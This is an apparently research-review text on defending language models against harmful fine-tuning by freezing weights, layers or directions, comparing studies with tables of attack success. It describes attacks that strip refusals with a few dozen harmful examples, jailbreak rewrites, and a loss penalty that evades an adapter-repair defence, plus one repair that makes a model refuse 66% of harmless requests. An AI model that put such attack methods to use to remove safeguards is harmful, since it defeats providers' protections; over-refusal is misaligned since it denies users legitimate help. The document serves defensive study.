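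Li and Kim looked for this decision inside the model by comparing its internal state for a harmful question with its states for the same question followed by the start of a refusal or the start of a compliant answer. They tested versions of three Llama models with and without safety training. In the safety-trained versions, the state for the question alone was closer to the state for the question with the refusal. Versions trained only to follow instructions showed no comparable preference for refusing. Li and Kim call this evidence necessary but insufficient. They saw the preference in every layer, including the first few, which does not fit well with the idea that the safety layers form a band in the middle. But the two findings come from different tests, and in this one the added words give even the earliest layers different text to process.

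They then pruned (removed) units to see what the model could no longer do, and sorted the units into four groups. Exclusive safety units mainly affect refusals, exclusive utility units mainly affect general ability, complex units affect both, and redundant units affect neither much. The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat follow, with accuracy averaged over standard question-answering tests.

| Units removed | Share of the model | Accuracy | Attack success with system prompt | Attack success without it |
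|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.3% | 3% | 18% |
| Exclusive safety units | 1.3% | 56.9% | 19% | 84% |
| Exclusive utility units | 13.3% | 42.7% | 23% | 48% |
| Redundant units | 14.8% | 55.5% | 6% | 19% |

Subtracting the other groups leaves about 71% of the model as complex units. Removing the "exclusive" utility units raised attack success from 18% to 48%, which suggests that the groups overlap more than their names imply. The increase may instead be a side effect of damaging the model, which predicted ordinary text far worse without those units. A model that can hardly write a sentence may also be unable to refuse a request.

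For fine-tuning, Li and Kim froze 7.5% of the model. Because the exclusive safety units make up only 1.3% of Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1.4% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the frozen set must contain other units, presumably complex ones. They report that the model kept its safety while it adapted to new tasks, and they claim to be the first to preserve safety against fine-tuning attacks this way. The claim is bold, given that Wei and colleagues froze about nine times that share and found almost no protection against fine-tuning with a hundred examples. Li and Kim also propose using the same sorting in reverse, by putting safety training into redundant units, about 20% of the pre-trained model, so that general ability suffers less.

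### Directions instead of weights

Each of these methods freezes entries of the weight matrix. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* that these are the wrong things to freeze, because safety depends on combinations of weights.

For example, suppose a row has two weights, (1, 2), and harmful requests reach it as the input (0.6, 0.8). The output is 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2. If a mask freezes the first weight and training moves the second from 2 to 2.6, the output for harmful requests rises to 2.68, although half the row is frozen. To keep the output at 2.2, the mask has to apply to this weighted sum of the two weights. The row can also be described by its response to the direction (0.6, 0.8), which is 2.2, and its response to the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6), which is 0.4. If the first response stays at 2.2 and training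 moves the second from 0.4 to 1.4, the row becomes (0.2, 2.6). Both weights have changed, but the output for harmful requests is still 2.2.

The method, called WSR-Tune, does this for real matrices. The researchers run the model on harmful requests paired with refusals and collect the inputs that each weight matrix W receives. With a standard technique called singular value decomposition they find a full set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly those inputs point along them. These directions form the columns of a matrix U, which they compute once and keep for the whole of fine-tuning. They rewrite the weights as

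$$\widetilde W = W U$$

so each entry of the new matrix is one row's response to one direction. They score each entry by the size of its gradient on the safety examples, freeze the top 10% in each matrix and train the others. If the mask m is 0 for frozen entries and 1 for the rest, the change to the original matrix is

$$\Delta W = (m \odot \Delta\widetilde W)\,U^{\top}$$

The freeze therefore fixes the responses to those directions, while almost any individual weight can change. In a test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 98.2% of the original weights were only partly constrained, meaning that each could change as long as the others changed to match. To check the freeze, a provider would have to multiply both the original and updated weights by U before comparing them, and allow for rounding. The guarantee covers only the frozen responses, and if earlier layers change, harmful requests may arrive along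 other directions.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat for three passes on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They measured safety with AdvBench requests, both in plain form and as rewritten by three jailbreak methods (AutoDAN, PAIR and PAP) to get past a model's refusals. The attack success rates below are averages over these four forms.

| What the run froze | Attack success | Maths accuracy |
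|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Weights chosen by the method of Wei and colleagues | 15.8% | 40.3% |
| Weights with the largest safety gradients | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| Responses with the largest safety gradients (WSR-Tune) | 6.9% | 39.0% |

The change of coordinates accounts for a small part of this improvement. An ordinary mask over single weights lowered attack success by 11.6 points. The new coordinates lowered it by another 2.3 points, but also reduced accuracy by 1.4 points. Arbitrary choices within WSR-Tune changed the result by a similar amount. Mixing the outputs in a different but equally valid way gave 8.2%, scoring with half the safety data gave 9.1%, and freezing 30% instead of 10% gave 8.1%. All runs used the same random seed, so it's hard to tell whether the 2.3-point advantage is real or due to chance.

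The method's advantage is clearer in a second comparison, on another safety-tuned Llama-2-7B. Attack success was 53.8% with nothing frozen, and freezing 10%, 30% and 50% of the ordinary weights reduced it to 34.0%, 21.4% and 18.4%. WSR-Tune reduced it to 14.7% with 10% frozen. The researchers also measured how selective the two kinds of mask are, using examples that were not used to build them. In ordinary coordinates, the frozen 10% covered 32% of the activation energy (the summed squares of the inputs) for safety examples and 29% for maths problems. In the new coordinates, the figures were 53% and 36%. The new coordinates therefore separate safety from the task better, but still far from completely.

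When the team put the AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat directly, attack success was zero even with nothing frozen, so the 20.8% came entirely from the jailbreak versions. The experiment therefore measures how well freezing keeps a model resistant to jailbreaks after mild fine-tuning, whereas the two 2024 experiments on freezing weights and layers measured whether the model still refused plain requests. There was less damage to prevent on newer models, where WSR-Tune reduced average attack success from 9.3% to 5.6% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 3.6% to 2.7% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and from 5.4% to 5.0% on Gemma-2-9B-IT.

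The same tests included SN-Tune, which Kim and colleagues describe as freezing safety-critical neurons, limited here to at most 1% of the model. On all six models in the main comparison, attack success was higher with SN-Tune than with nothing frozen. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 54.4% with SN-Tune and 9.3% with nothing frozen. Freezing 1% of the weights should hardly alter a training run, so the cause may be another part of the procedure, such as how the models were safety-tuned beforehand. The result does not refute Li and Kim, whose method was not in the comparison, but it casts some doubt on the idea that freezing a few well-chosen neurons is enough to preserve safety.

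SafeGrad, which Yi and colleagues published in 2026, edits the gradient instead of freezing weights. It computes one gradient for the customer's task and another for safety. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the method removes the part of the task gradient that conflicts with the safety gradient and then combines the two. Suppose a model has two weights, the safety gradient is (1, 1) and the task gradient is (3, −5). A small step of size η against the task gradient would raise the safety loss by 2η. Removing the conflicting part leaves (4, −4), and a step against that leaves the safety loss unchanged, to a first approximation. A mask that froze the first weight would leave (0, −5) and raise the safety loss by 5η. This is worse than using no mask, because the first weight's movement had been offsetting part of the increase caused by the second. SafeGrad avoids this problem, but it needs a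 safety gradient during training, which it gets by penalising differences between the model's output probabilities and those of a frozen safe copy. It also doesn't guarantee that any particular weight or response stays fixed, so a provider has no fixed value to compare afterwards. WSR-Tune, by contrast, chooses which weights to freeze once, before fine-tuning, and keeps the same ones frozen throughout.

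### Why the results disagree

Three of the studies fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on harmless data and then tested it with plain AdvBench requests, so their results can be compared.

| Study | Fine-tuning data | Attack success, nothing frozen | Attack success, with a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 100 Alpaca examples | 94% | 89%, with 67% of the weights frozen |
| Li and colleagues | Thousands of ordinary examples | 10.6% | 2.9%, with 9 of 32 layers frozen |
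| Li and colleagues | Thousands of examples, half with a backdoor | 60.6% | 5.6%, with the same layers frozen |
| Kim and colleagues | GSM8K | 0% | 0%, with WSR-Tune |

The best-supported explanation is the arrangement of the frozen weights. Li and colleagues compared freezing scattered weights with freezing a band of layers, using the same models, data, scorer and share of frozen weights, and only the band worked. A plausible reason is that a fully frozen layer still gives the same output for the same input. If a mask instead freezes 28% of the weights throughout the model, nearly every row still has writable weights, so every layer can start computing something else. This difference follows from arithmetic, but it is conjecture that it explains the preserved refusals, because training can also change the inputs that reach a frozen layer. The same reasoning would favour freezing whole neurons,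 as Li and Kim do, over freezing scattered weights, because a fully frozen row also keeps its response to a given input.

Kim and colleagues more than halved attack success with a scattered mask, so the arrangement of the frozen weights can't be the whole explanation. Their fine-tuning was much gentler, though. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference between the 2024 results either. In the scattered-weight experiment, protection disappeared as the number of examples rose from 10 to 100, yet SPPFT still preserved safety after thousands.

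The learning rate may matter more. In the scattered-weight experiment, a hundred harmless examples raised attack success on Llama-2-7B-chat to 94%, while thousands raised it to 10.6% in the experiment on layers. Each example evidently changed the model far more in the scattered-weight experiment. A high learning rate or many passes over the data would have that effect, and would also let the writable weights compensate more for the frozen ones. Wei and colleagues do not report their learning rate, so this is a guess. The backdoor result is evidence against this being the full explanation, because attack success there reached 60.6% in the unprotected model but only 5.6% with frozen layers.

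The choice of scorer can explain only a little of the gap between 89% and 2.9%. Scoring with a list of refusal phrases counts garbled or evasive answers as successful attacks, which may have inflated the figures in the scattered-weight experiment. But when Kim and colleagues rescored the same answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat with WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise refusals, attack success moved only from 20.8% to 17.6% with nothing frozen, and from 6.9% to 7.4% with WSR-Tune.

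The 2026 results weaken the negative finding of 2024 but do not overturn it. Freezing the weights that Wei and colleagues' method would select gave some protection in a mild run, and choosing weights by gradient alone gave more. For plain requests after harmless fine-tuning, freezing the band of middle layers (SPPFT) has the strongest results. However, those results come from the team that proposed SPPFT and were obtained on models from 2023 and 2024, and Kim and colleagues did not include the method in their comparison.

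## Does freezing stop an attacker who chooses the training data?

A hostile customer of a hosted fine-tuning service cannot remove the mask but can fill the training data with harmful examples. In the most direct test of freezing against such a customer, Lee and colleagues found that models with at least half of their layers frozen refused almost nothing after training on a hundred harmful examples. With five or ten examples, the same kind of freeze sometimes preserved nearly all refusals, so the outcome depends on how many examples the attacker chooses to include.

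### How the test worked

Lee and colleagues used six open models from four families. Two share a Llama base (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu-3-8B-DPO), two are OLMo-2 models of different sizes, and the others are Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Yi-1.5-9B-Chat. They excluded a seventh, Mistral-7B-Instruct, because it refused only 16–18% of harmful requests to begin with.

For each attack, they drew between 5 and 100 harmful requests with compliant answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset, and trained a rank-16 adapter on them for three passes. They repeated each run with three random seeds, which changed the training examples, the adapter's starting values, the training order and the test requests. Each model then answered 100 AdvBench requests. An answer counted as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" and the original model rated it as fluent, a check that excluded most gibberish.

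To decide how many layers to freeze, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the original model and an attacked one on the same tokens, and replaced the attacked model's internal state at one layer with the original's. On Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate was at most 5% after a replacement at layer 12, but 77–91% after one at layer 15. The attack had also changed the layers above 15, but those layers still produced refusals when they received the original model's state. This suggested that the important damage was in the lower layers, and that freezing them might prevent it.

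For each model they therefore froze every layer from the bottom up to roughly the depth where refusals returned. On Llama this meant layers 0 to 17, which left a small margin. The measured depth varied between runs, and in some runs on OLMo-2-7B and Yi, the frozen layers stopped slightly short of it. The matched freeze started from the top of the network instead.

### A hundred harmful examples

The table gives refusal rates after training on a hundred harmful examples, with the range over the three seeds.

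| Model | Layers frozen | Before the attack | Nothing frozen | Lower layers frozen | Matched freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 1–6% | 0–3% | 1–4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 0–2% | 6–7% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 0–1% | 0–2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0–1% | 0% | 2–7% |
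| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0% | 0–1% | 0–1% |

The refusals disappeared even though the freeze worked as intended. Lee and colleagues report that the frozen layers were bit-identical to the originals.

Those runs trained adapters, so the researchers repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with a gradient mask and full fine-tuning. Refusal again fell to 0–1%. Freezing the lower layers hardly hindered the attack, with a final training loss on the harmful examples of 0.14–0.16, compared with 0.13–0.17 when no layers were frozen. The matched freeze made the examples harder to learn, with a loss of 0.39–0.42, but refusal still fell to 0–1%, so a model can stop refusing well before it has learned the harmful data closely.

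Lee and colleagues say their attacker knows which layers the provider has frozen, but the attack on the freeze does not use that knowledge. The data, the loss and the number of passes are the same as when nothing is frozen, and training updates whichever weights it can. A provider would therefore gain nothing by keeping the mask secret. In the runs where freezing succeeded, the attacker had not tailored anything to the freeze.

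Freezing every layer except the last helped on two of the six models. OLMo-2-13B still refused 90–96% of requests and OLMo-2-7B refused 66–73%, while the other four models refused at most 11%. It is unclear whether a customer could teach a model a useful task by training only one layer, because the researchers measured task learning only with 18 of Llama's layers frozen.

All of this evidence comes from ordinary supervised fine-tuning of models with at most 14 billion weights, using harmful examples from one source. The results were so consistent across the six models that a different outcome on a similar model would be surprising. The evidence is weaker for much larger models and for services that fine-tune by reinforcement learning.

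### The published safety layers under the same attack

SPPFT, which freezes a band of middle layers, had the strongest results on harmless data. Lee and colleagues re-tested it on the same four models, using full fine-tuning with a mask over the published bands. The matched freeze here covered an equally wide band higher in the network. Refusal rates after a hundred harmful examples were as follows:

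| Model | Frozen band | Before the attack | Nothing frozen | Published band frozen | Matched freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 98–100% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 | 99–100% | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| gemma-2b-it | 6–11 | 93–97% | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 99–100% | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

Only gemma-2b-it showed a visible benefit, and on one of its three seeds the matched freeze did better than the published band. So the position of the freeze hardly mattered with explicitly harmful data. It mattered a great deal when Li and colleagues used data that taught a model to open every answer by agreeing. In their test, Llama-2-7b-chat answered 7% of AdvBench requests with the safety layers frozen, 71% with the layers below them frozen and 51% with the layers above them frozen.

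Li and colleagues' original evaluation covered more than the backdoor and ordinary instruction data that Lee and colleagues describe. It also mixed harmful examples into ordinary data, and found that SPPFT protected less as the harmful share grew. Li and colleagues also tested reverse DPO, which trains the model to prefer the harmful answer in each pair. Freezing the safety layers reduced the share of AdvBench requests answered after this attack from 41.6% to 10.8% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 26.5% to 12.1% on Llama-2-7b-chat.

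One of Li and colleagues' mixtures contained 100 harmful examples, as many as in the re-test, and 1,000 ordinary ones. With its safety layers frozen, Llama-2-7b-chat answered 25.6% of AdvBench requests after training on this mixture, and Phi-3-mini answered 23.3%. In the re-test, both models refused at most a tenth of requests with the same layers frozen. The ordinary examples may have diluted the harmful ones. The training was probably gentler too, since Li and colleagues lowered the learning rate to 0.00001 for the harmful mixtures, 30 times lower than in their other runs on Llama-2-7b-chat and 60 times lower for Phi-3-mini. Even with nothing frozen, Llama-2-7b-chat answered only 53.7% of requests after training on this mixture. Both sets of results would make sense if freezing protects against a mild attack but fails against a stronger one. Both teams found that freezing protected less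 as the number of harmful examples rose, but neither varied the learning rate on its own, so it is unclear how much the lower rate contributed.

The two teams also assumed different attackers. Li and colleagues assume that the provider filters out explicitly harmful uploads and that the customer does not know where the safety layers are. The assumption about filtering matters more, because the re-test used the kind of data that the filter is supposed to catch, while the customer's knowledge matters little for the reason given above.

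A customer could disguise the data, as Qi and colleagues did with their "Absolutely Obedient Agent" examples, which passed every filter they tried. But SPPFT did best on datasets that, like those examples, contained no harmful requests and taught the model to agree. A provider that combined a good filter with a freeze might therefore do better than the re-test suggests. Neither team tested that combination against disguised data designed to defeat it, and Li and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

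### Small doses and contaminated data

Testing a freeze at a low dose is informative only if the attack succeeds without the freeze. The number of examples this takes varies by model, so Lee and colleagues compared the models at different doses. The figures are again refusal rates.

| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Lower layers frozen | Matched freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
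| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

On Llama and OLMo-2-7B, freezing the lower layers preserved almost all refusals and the matched freeze preserved far fewer, so the patching measurement had identified layers that matter for refusal. Protection was partial on Tulu and Qwen. On Yi, the matched freeze worked nearly as well as freezing the lower layers, so freezing any 40 of its 48 layers may have been enough to weaken such a small attack. The test was inconclusive on OLMo-2-13B because neither 5 nor 10 examples removed its refusals even with nothing frozen.

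On Llama, the freeze still worked with 10 harmful examples in the training data but had failed by 25. A hostile customer can easily find 25 such examples, so the freeze offers little security against a deliberate attack. It is more useful when an honest customer's data contains a few harmful examples by accident.

To test that case, Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on sets of a hundred examples that mixed harmful ones with ordinary Alpaca instructions.

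| Harmful share | Nothing frozen | 18 lower layers frozen | Matched freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

With 5% harmful data, the freeze preserved most refusals and interfered little with the customer's training. The model's loss on held-out Alpaca answers was 1.94 before training, 1.52–1.56 after training with the freeze and 1.44–1.53 without it. The matched freeze gave an even lower loss, 1.35–1.37, so the lower layers seem more useful for learning this task than the upper ones. Freezing the lower layers therefore seems to hinder learning slightly more than freezing the upper ones.

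Every set had a hundred examples, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of harmful examples matters or their share of the data. The 5% sets contained five harmful examples, and the freeze also held when the model was trained on five harmful examples alone. The mixed run took many more training steps, but refusals survived fairly well in both runs, so longer training by itself does not seem to break the freeze. A provider can't assume from these results that 5% is a safe limit for a much larger dataset.

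A filter could in principle remove enough harmful examples for freezing to work. If it caught nine in ten, a customer who uploaded a hundred would get about ten through, and freezing still protected Llama against ten. The customer could upload a thousand to get about a hundred through, but the filter would flag the other nine hundred, and the provider might then refuse the job.

The range might also shrink if the customer could train for longer or with a higher learning rate. The freezing runs on small doses all used three passes, while customers of OpenAI's service in 2023 could choose the number of passes. *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem in two related defences. LDIFS penalises changes in the model's internal representations. Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety data, and penalises large movements of the weights.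 Both protected less when the learning rate was higher or the training longer, and customers sometimes need those settings for the model to learn their task well.

Both defences also weakened with more harmful data. As the harmful share of 5,000 training examples rose from 5% to 50%, the share of answers that a moderation model flagged as unsafe rose from 60.9% to 72.1% under Lisa, and from 76.7% to 80.2% with no defence. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that defences which constrain the weights get much worse as the harmful share rises from 5% to 30%, though it proposes a rival method, which that finding favours. These defences discourage changes to the weights instead of forbidding them, and the attackers did not design their attacks to evade them. These results are evidence that a defence tested at one harmful share and one learning rate may fail at others, but they do not show how quickly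 a hard freeze would fail.

### Fewer refusals, but also less harm

Lee and colleagues also scored the same answers with Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies an answer to a given request as safe or unsafe. By this measure, freezing the lower layers reduced harm on all six models, although the freeze appears useless at a hundred examples when judged by refusal rates. The table gives the share of answers rated unsafe after training on a hundred harmful examples.

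| Model | Nothing frozen | Lower layers frozen | Matched freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 89–95% | 23–63% | 88–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

Both scorers can be right because an answer can fail to refuse and still give the attacker nothing useful. When asked for a program to steal data from a company, the frozen Llama model repeated the request and added that it "is highly illegal and unethical". When asked how to teach people to harass others online, it repeated the phrase as a question and recommended being "respectful and kind". Neither answer contains a listed refusal phrase or helps anyone do harm.

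Across the six models, 535 of 1,800 answers from versions with frozen lower layers matched no refusal phrase but were safe according to Llama-Guard, compared with 131 of 1,800 when nothing was frozen. Only one of the 535 was gibberish, and 360 contained a legal or ethical warning. The effect was small on Llama (27 of 300 answers) and large on OLMo-2-13B (161 of 300).

For a provider worried about what a tuned model will help people do, the Llama-Guard score is the more relevant of the two. Freezing improved this score, and the improvement depended on which layers were frozen, since the matched freeze produced little of it on any model except Qwen. But about 70% of the frozen models' answers were still unsafe, compared with at most 9% before the attack. The models also gave only their most probable answer to each request, so a customer who asked several times might get a harmful answer more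 often than these figures suggest.

### Five checks for a defence of this kind

Lee and colleagues draw five checks from their failures, some of which concern another defence that repairs the model after fine-tuning. A rank-16 adapter changes each weight matrix by a sum of at most 16 simple pieces, which singular value decomposition can separate and order by size. Removing the two largest pieces from every matrix restored refusal to 76–100% on four models, as long as the attacker trained only the attention matrices and stopped after three passes.

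1. Tell the attacker how the defence works. Freezing took no special effort to defeat. To defeat the repair, the researchers added a penalty to the loss that spread the change evenly over all 16 pieces. The two largest then held 15% of the change, measured by squared size, compared with about 60% in an ordinary attack, and refusal stayed at 0% after their removal. A customer who only uploads data could not add such a penalty, but a customer who writes the loss, as on Tinker, could.

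2. Report the range over which the defence works. The freeze on Llama preserved refusals at five harmful examples and lost them by a hundred, so a test at only one of those doses would have been misleading.

3. Test harmless requests as well. One attempted repair added the original model's refusal direction back into the activations of Qwen2.5-14B. Refusal of harmful requests rose to 98%, almost the original 99%, but the model also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests, and the original had refused none of them.

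4. Compare the defence with a cruder intervention of the same size. The researchers built a repair modelled on Safe LoRA, which keeps only the part of a change that lies along directions in which safety training had moved the weights. Against the attack that spreads its changes, this brought refusal to 94–98%. Shrinking the whole change by the same amount, with no regard for direction, also gave 94–98%. The matched freeze is the equivalent control for frozen layers.

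5. Give the provider a way to notice when the defence has failed. The researchers built a detector that looked for unusually even changes and set its threshold using 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama. It flagged only 3 of the 14 attacks that the repair had failed to undo, and ten of the eleven it missed were ordinary harmful fine-tunes. Checking the frozen weights bit for bit would be no better as a warning, since they match the originals even when the model has stopped refusing.

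## Why can training get round frozen weights?

A frozen weight keeps its value, but the model's behaviour also depends on what the other weights do with it. A network with only two weights is enough to show the problem:

$$y = b \cdot a \cdot x$$

Suppose a network multiplies its input x by two weights, a and b. With x = 1, a = 2 and b = 3, the output is 6, which the developer wants to keep. An attacker trains the network towards −6 while a is frozen. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for b is the error times a, or 12 × 2 = 24. At a learning rate of 0.05, the first step takes b from 3 to 1.8 and the output from 6 to 3.6. Each later step removes a fifth of the remaining error, until b settles at −3 and the output at −6, with a still exactly 2.

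If neither weight had been frozen, training would have reached −6 by changing a from 2 to −2. Small steps change a² and b² by the same amount, so b² − a² stays at 5, and b dips to about 2.2 before returning to 3. Someone who compared the network before and after would find that only a had changed, and that restoring its old value brought the output back to 6. Freezing a doesn't prevent the change, even though this comparison suggests it would, because training then flips the sign of b instead.

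### When a freeze is enough

Freezing weights protects a behaviour only if training can't reach any setting of the writable weights that produces the unwanted behaviour. In the two-weight network, freezing a at 0 would work because the output would be 0 whatever b was, but it would also make the network useless.

A language model has a similar problem. Its frozen lower layers pass a representation of the request up to the writable layers. They could make a harmful answer impossible by withholding information needed to write it, but the model needs much of the same information to answer harmless requests or to recognise what it should refuse. Lee and colleagues found that information about whether a prompt is harmful survives an attack. They trained classifiers to spot harmful prompts from the original models' activations. The classifiers still scored 0.75 to 0.995 (0.5 is chance) on models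 attacked with a hundred harmful examples, although those models had almost stopped refusing. PackNet could guarantee its old behaviour only because it switched off the weights trained later whenever it ran an old task.

The number of frozen weights is a poor predictor of what a model can still learn. In *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, Xu and Zhang (2024) froze nearly all of a model's weights, chosen at random, and trained the rest on 11 ordinary language tasks with 1,000 examples each. On OPT-13b, which has 13 billion weights, they trained only 0.001% of them, or about 130,000. The average score was 75.15, compared with 75.82 for full fine-tuning. The gap was larger for the smallest model they tried, with 125 million weights, which scored 57.03 instead of 62.36. They did not test refusal, but if training 130,000 scattered weights is enough for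 a model to learn these tasks, it may also be enough to make a model stop refusing requests.

In practice, "reachable" also depends on the attacker's budget and what counts as success. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), a proposal for protecting a small safety-critical part of a model, assumes an attacker with one 80 GB graphics card and about a hundred harmful examples. The attacker can train every exposed weight and wants a model that gives harmful answers but is still useful for other things. A freeze that only slows such an attack may be enough against a small budget, so the size of the delay matters.

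### How much a freeze slows training

For a small step of plain gradient descent, the loss falls by about the learning rate times the sum of the squared gradients of the weights that move. If the frozen weights hold a share s of the full sum, then

$$L(\theta - \eta\, m \odot g) \approx L(\theta) - \eta\,\lVert m \odot g \rVert^2 = L(\theta) - \eta\,(1-s)\,\lVert g \rVert^2$$

The masked step therefore makes a fraction 1 − s of the usual progress. In the four-weight network from earlier, the squared gradients were 36, 4, 1 and 4, and the mask froze the last two weights. So s is 5/45, or 0.11, and the masked step should make 89% of the usual progress. The loss actually fell by 0.320 with the mask and 0.349 without it, so the masked step made 92% of the usual progress.

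If the gradient stayed constant, training would need 1/(1 − s) times as many steps, or 2.5 times as many with s = 0.6. The hundred-example attack by Lee and colleagues took 75 steps (three passes over the data in batches of four), so with s = 0.6 it would need about 190 steps, or between seven and eight passes. Even with s = 0.9, it would need only 750 steps.

Mohtashami, Jaggi and Stich (2021), in *Masked Training of Neural Networks with Partial Gradients*, proved a more general result for stochastic gradient descent, which estimates gradients from small batches. Their result gives an upper limit on the number of steps needed to bring the average squared gradient below a chosen value. One term in the limit grows with 1/(1 − s), as in the simple estimate. The other comes from the random noise in small batches and grows with the square of 1/(1 − s). At s = 0.6, the two terms are therefore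 2.5 and 6.25 times larger than without a mask. Training may take fewer steps than this limit. The limit uses the largest s in the run, so it becomes useless if s ever approaches 1, when the writable weights have almost no gradient left. If that happens before the behaviour changes, the freeze has stopped the attack.

The constant-gradient estimate can be noticeably inaccurate even in a tiny network. In the two-weight example, s is 0.69 at the start, which predicts that training with the freeze takes 3.25 times as many steps as training without it. If the steps are small, cutting the error to 1% of its starting value takes only about 2.3 times as many. The gradient for the frozen weight a is proportional to b, so the freeze briefly does not slow training as b passes through zero.

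Adam and similar optimisers also change the calculation, because they move a weight with a small gradient about as far as one with a large gradient. Progress then depends more on the sum of the absolute gradients than on the sum of their squares. In the four-weight network, the frozen weights account for 3/11 (27%) of the sum of absolute gradients, compared with 11% of the sum of squares.

Whoever sets the learning rate can also make up for the delay by raising it, as long as training remains stable. Xu and Zhang found that sparse masks made this easier because the loss surface was less curved with fewer writable weights, so learning rates too high for full fine-tuning worked well. For the sparsest masks, the best rate was as high as 0.1. High rates were also necessary, because the solutions lay further from the starting point and training at ordinary rates did not reach them.

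A provider could cap the learning rate and the number of training passes, but these caps would not have protected the models that Lee and colleagues attacked with a hundred examples. Those models lost their refusals in three passes at the same learning rate with or without the freeze.

### Finding where refusal breaks

Lee and colleagues studied how those attacks succeeded with activation patching, which they had also used to choose which layers to freeze. This method replaces the attacked model's internal state at one layer with the original model's, and does so for every token of the answer.

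The researchers define the transition depth as the shallowest tested layer where patching restores at least half of the maximum refusal rate. They measure that maximum by patching the last layer, which leaves the attacked model only the final read-out to compute.

A patch might also produce refusals just by disrupting the answer, so the researchers also patched in the original model's state from other prompts. At layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, the state from the same prompt restored refusal to 90–95%, the state from a different harmful prompt to 47–55%, and the state from a harmless prompt to at most 7%. The restored refusals therefore depend on what the state contains.

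### Where the damage goes

On Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers repeated the hundred-example attack with different numbers of lower layers frozen and measured the transition depth each time.

| Frozen layers | Writable layers | Transition depth over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 15 |
| 0–5 | 26 | 15 |
| 0–11 | 20 | 15–18 |
| 0–17 | 14 | 27–28 |
| 0–23 | 8 | 29–30 |
| 0–27 | 4 | 30 or above |

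Freezing layers 0–5 made no difference, because training could still damage the same layers as before. Once the freeze covered layer 15, the transition (the layer where patches begin to restore refusals) had to move, because the attacked model is identical to the original up to the freeze boundary and a patch there changes nothing. The transition moved well past layer 18, the first writable layer. Patches at layers 18, 21 and 24 restored almost nothing, and refusals did not return until layer 27 or 28. The attack itself had changed, much as training in the two-weight network flipped b once a was frozen.

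The researchers also did the reverse, patching the attacked model's state into the original model. When layers 0–17 had been frozen during the attack, a patch at layer 28 reduced the original model's refusal rate from 93–95% to zero. The same patch from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left the refusal rate at 78–85%. The attack had therefore changed the upper layers in a way that specifically suppresses refusals.

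The shift was smaller on the other five models, each tested with one boundary. The transition was two layers above the boundary on Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, two or three on OLMo-2-13B, four on Yi-1.5-9B and four to nine on Qwen2.5-14B. It was never at the first writable layer. A ten-layer shift may be specific to Llama, but the attack succeeded on all six models using the layers that were still writable.

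These results fit Wei and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning creates new pathways around frozen safety weights. However, patching shows only the depth at which the model stops refusing, not the new pathway itself.

As the frozen region grew, training changed the model less in total but changed each writable matrix more. With layers 0–27 of Llama frozen, the size of the whole update (the square root of the sum of squared changes) was 0.55 of its size in the unrestricted attack, while the average update per writable matrix was 1.57 times as large. The four writable layers are an eighth of the model, so if each matrix had changed only as much as in the unrestricted attack, the total would have fallen to √(1/8), or about 0.35. A provider might therefore make a freeze more effective by limiting the size of the update, but this would also limit what honest customers could train.

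### Four, two or one writable layers

If the damage keeps moving to higher layers, a provider might freeze more layers until few are left to train. Lee and colleagues tested this on all six models, again with a hundred harmful examples. With only the last four layers trainable, five models lost most or all of their refusals, while OLMo-2-13B still refused 57–69% of requests.

The next table shows the results with one or two writable layers at the top of the network. "Unsafe" is the share of answers that Llama-Guard rated unsafe.

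| Model | Refused, last two writable | Refused, last one writable | Unsafe, last two writable | Unsafe, last one writable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–1% | 0–3% | 63–71% | 45–62% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 1–4% | 0–4% | 8–20% | 51–61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6–13% | 7–10% | 0–3% | 0–3% |
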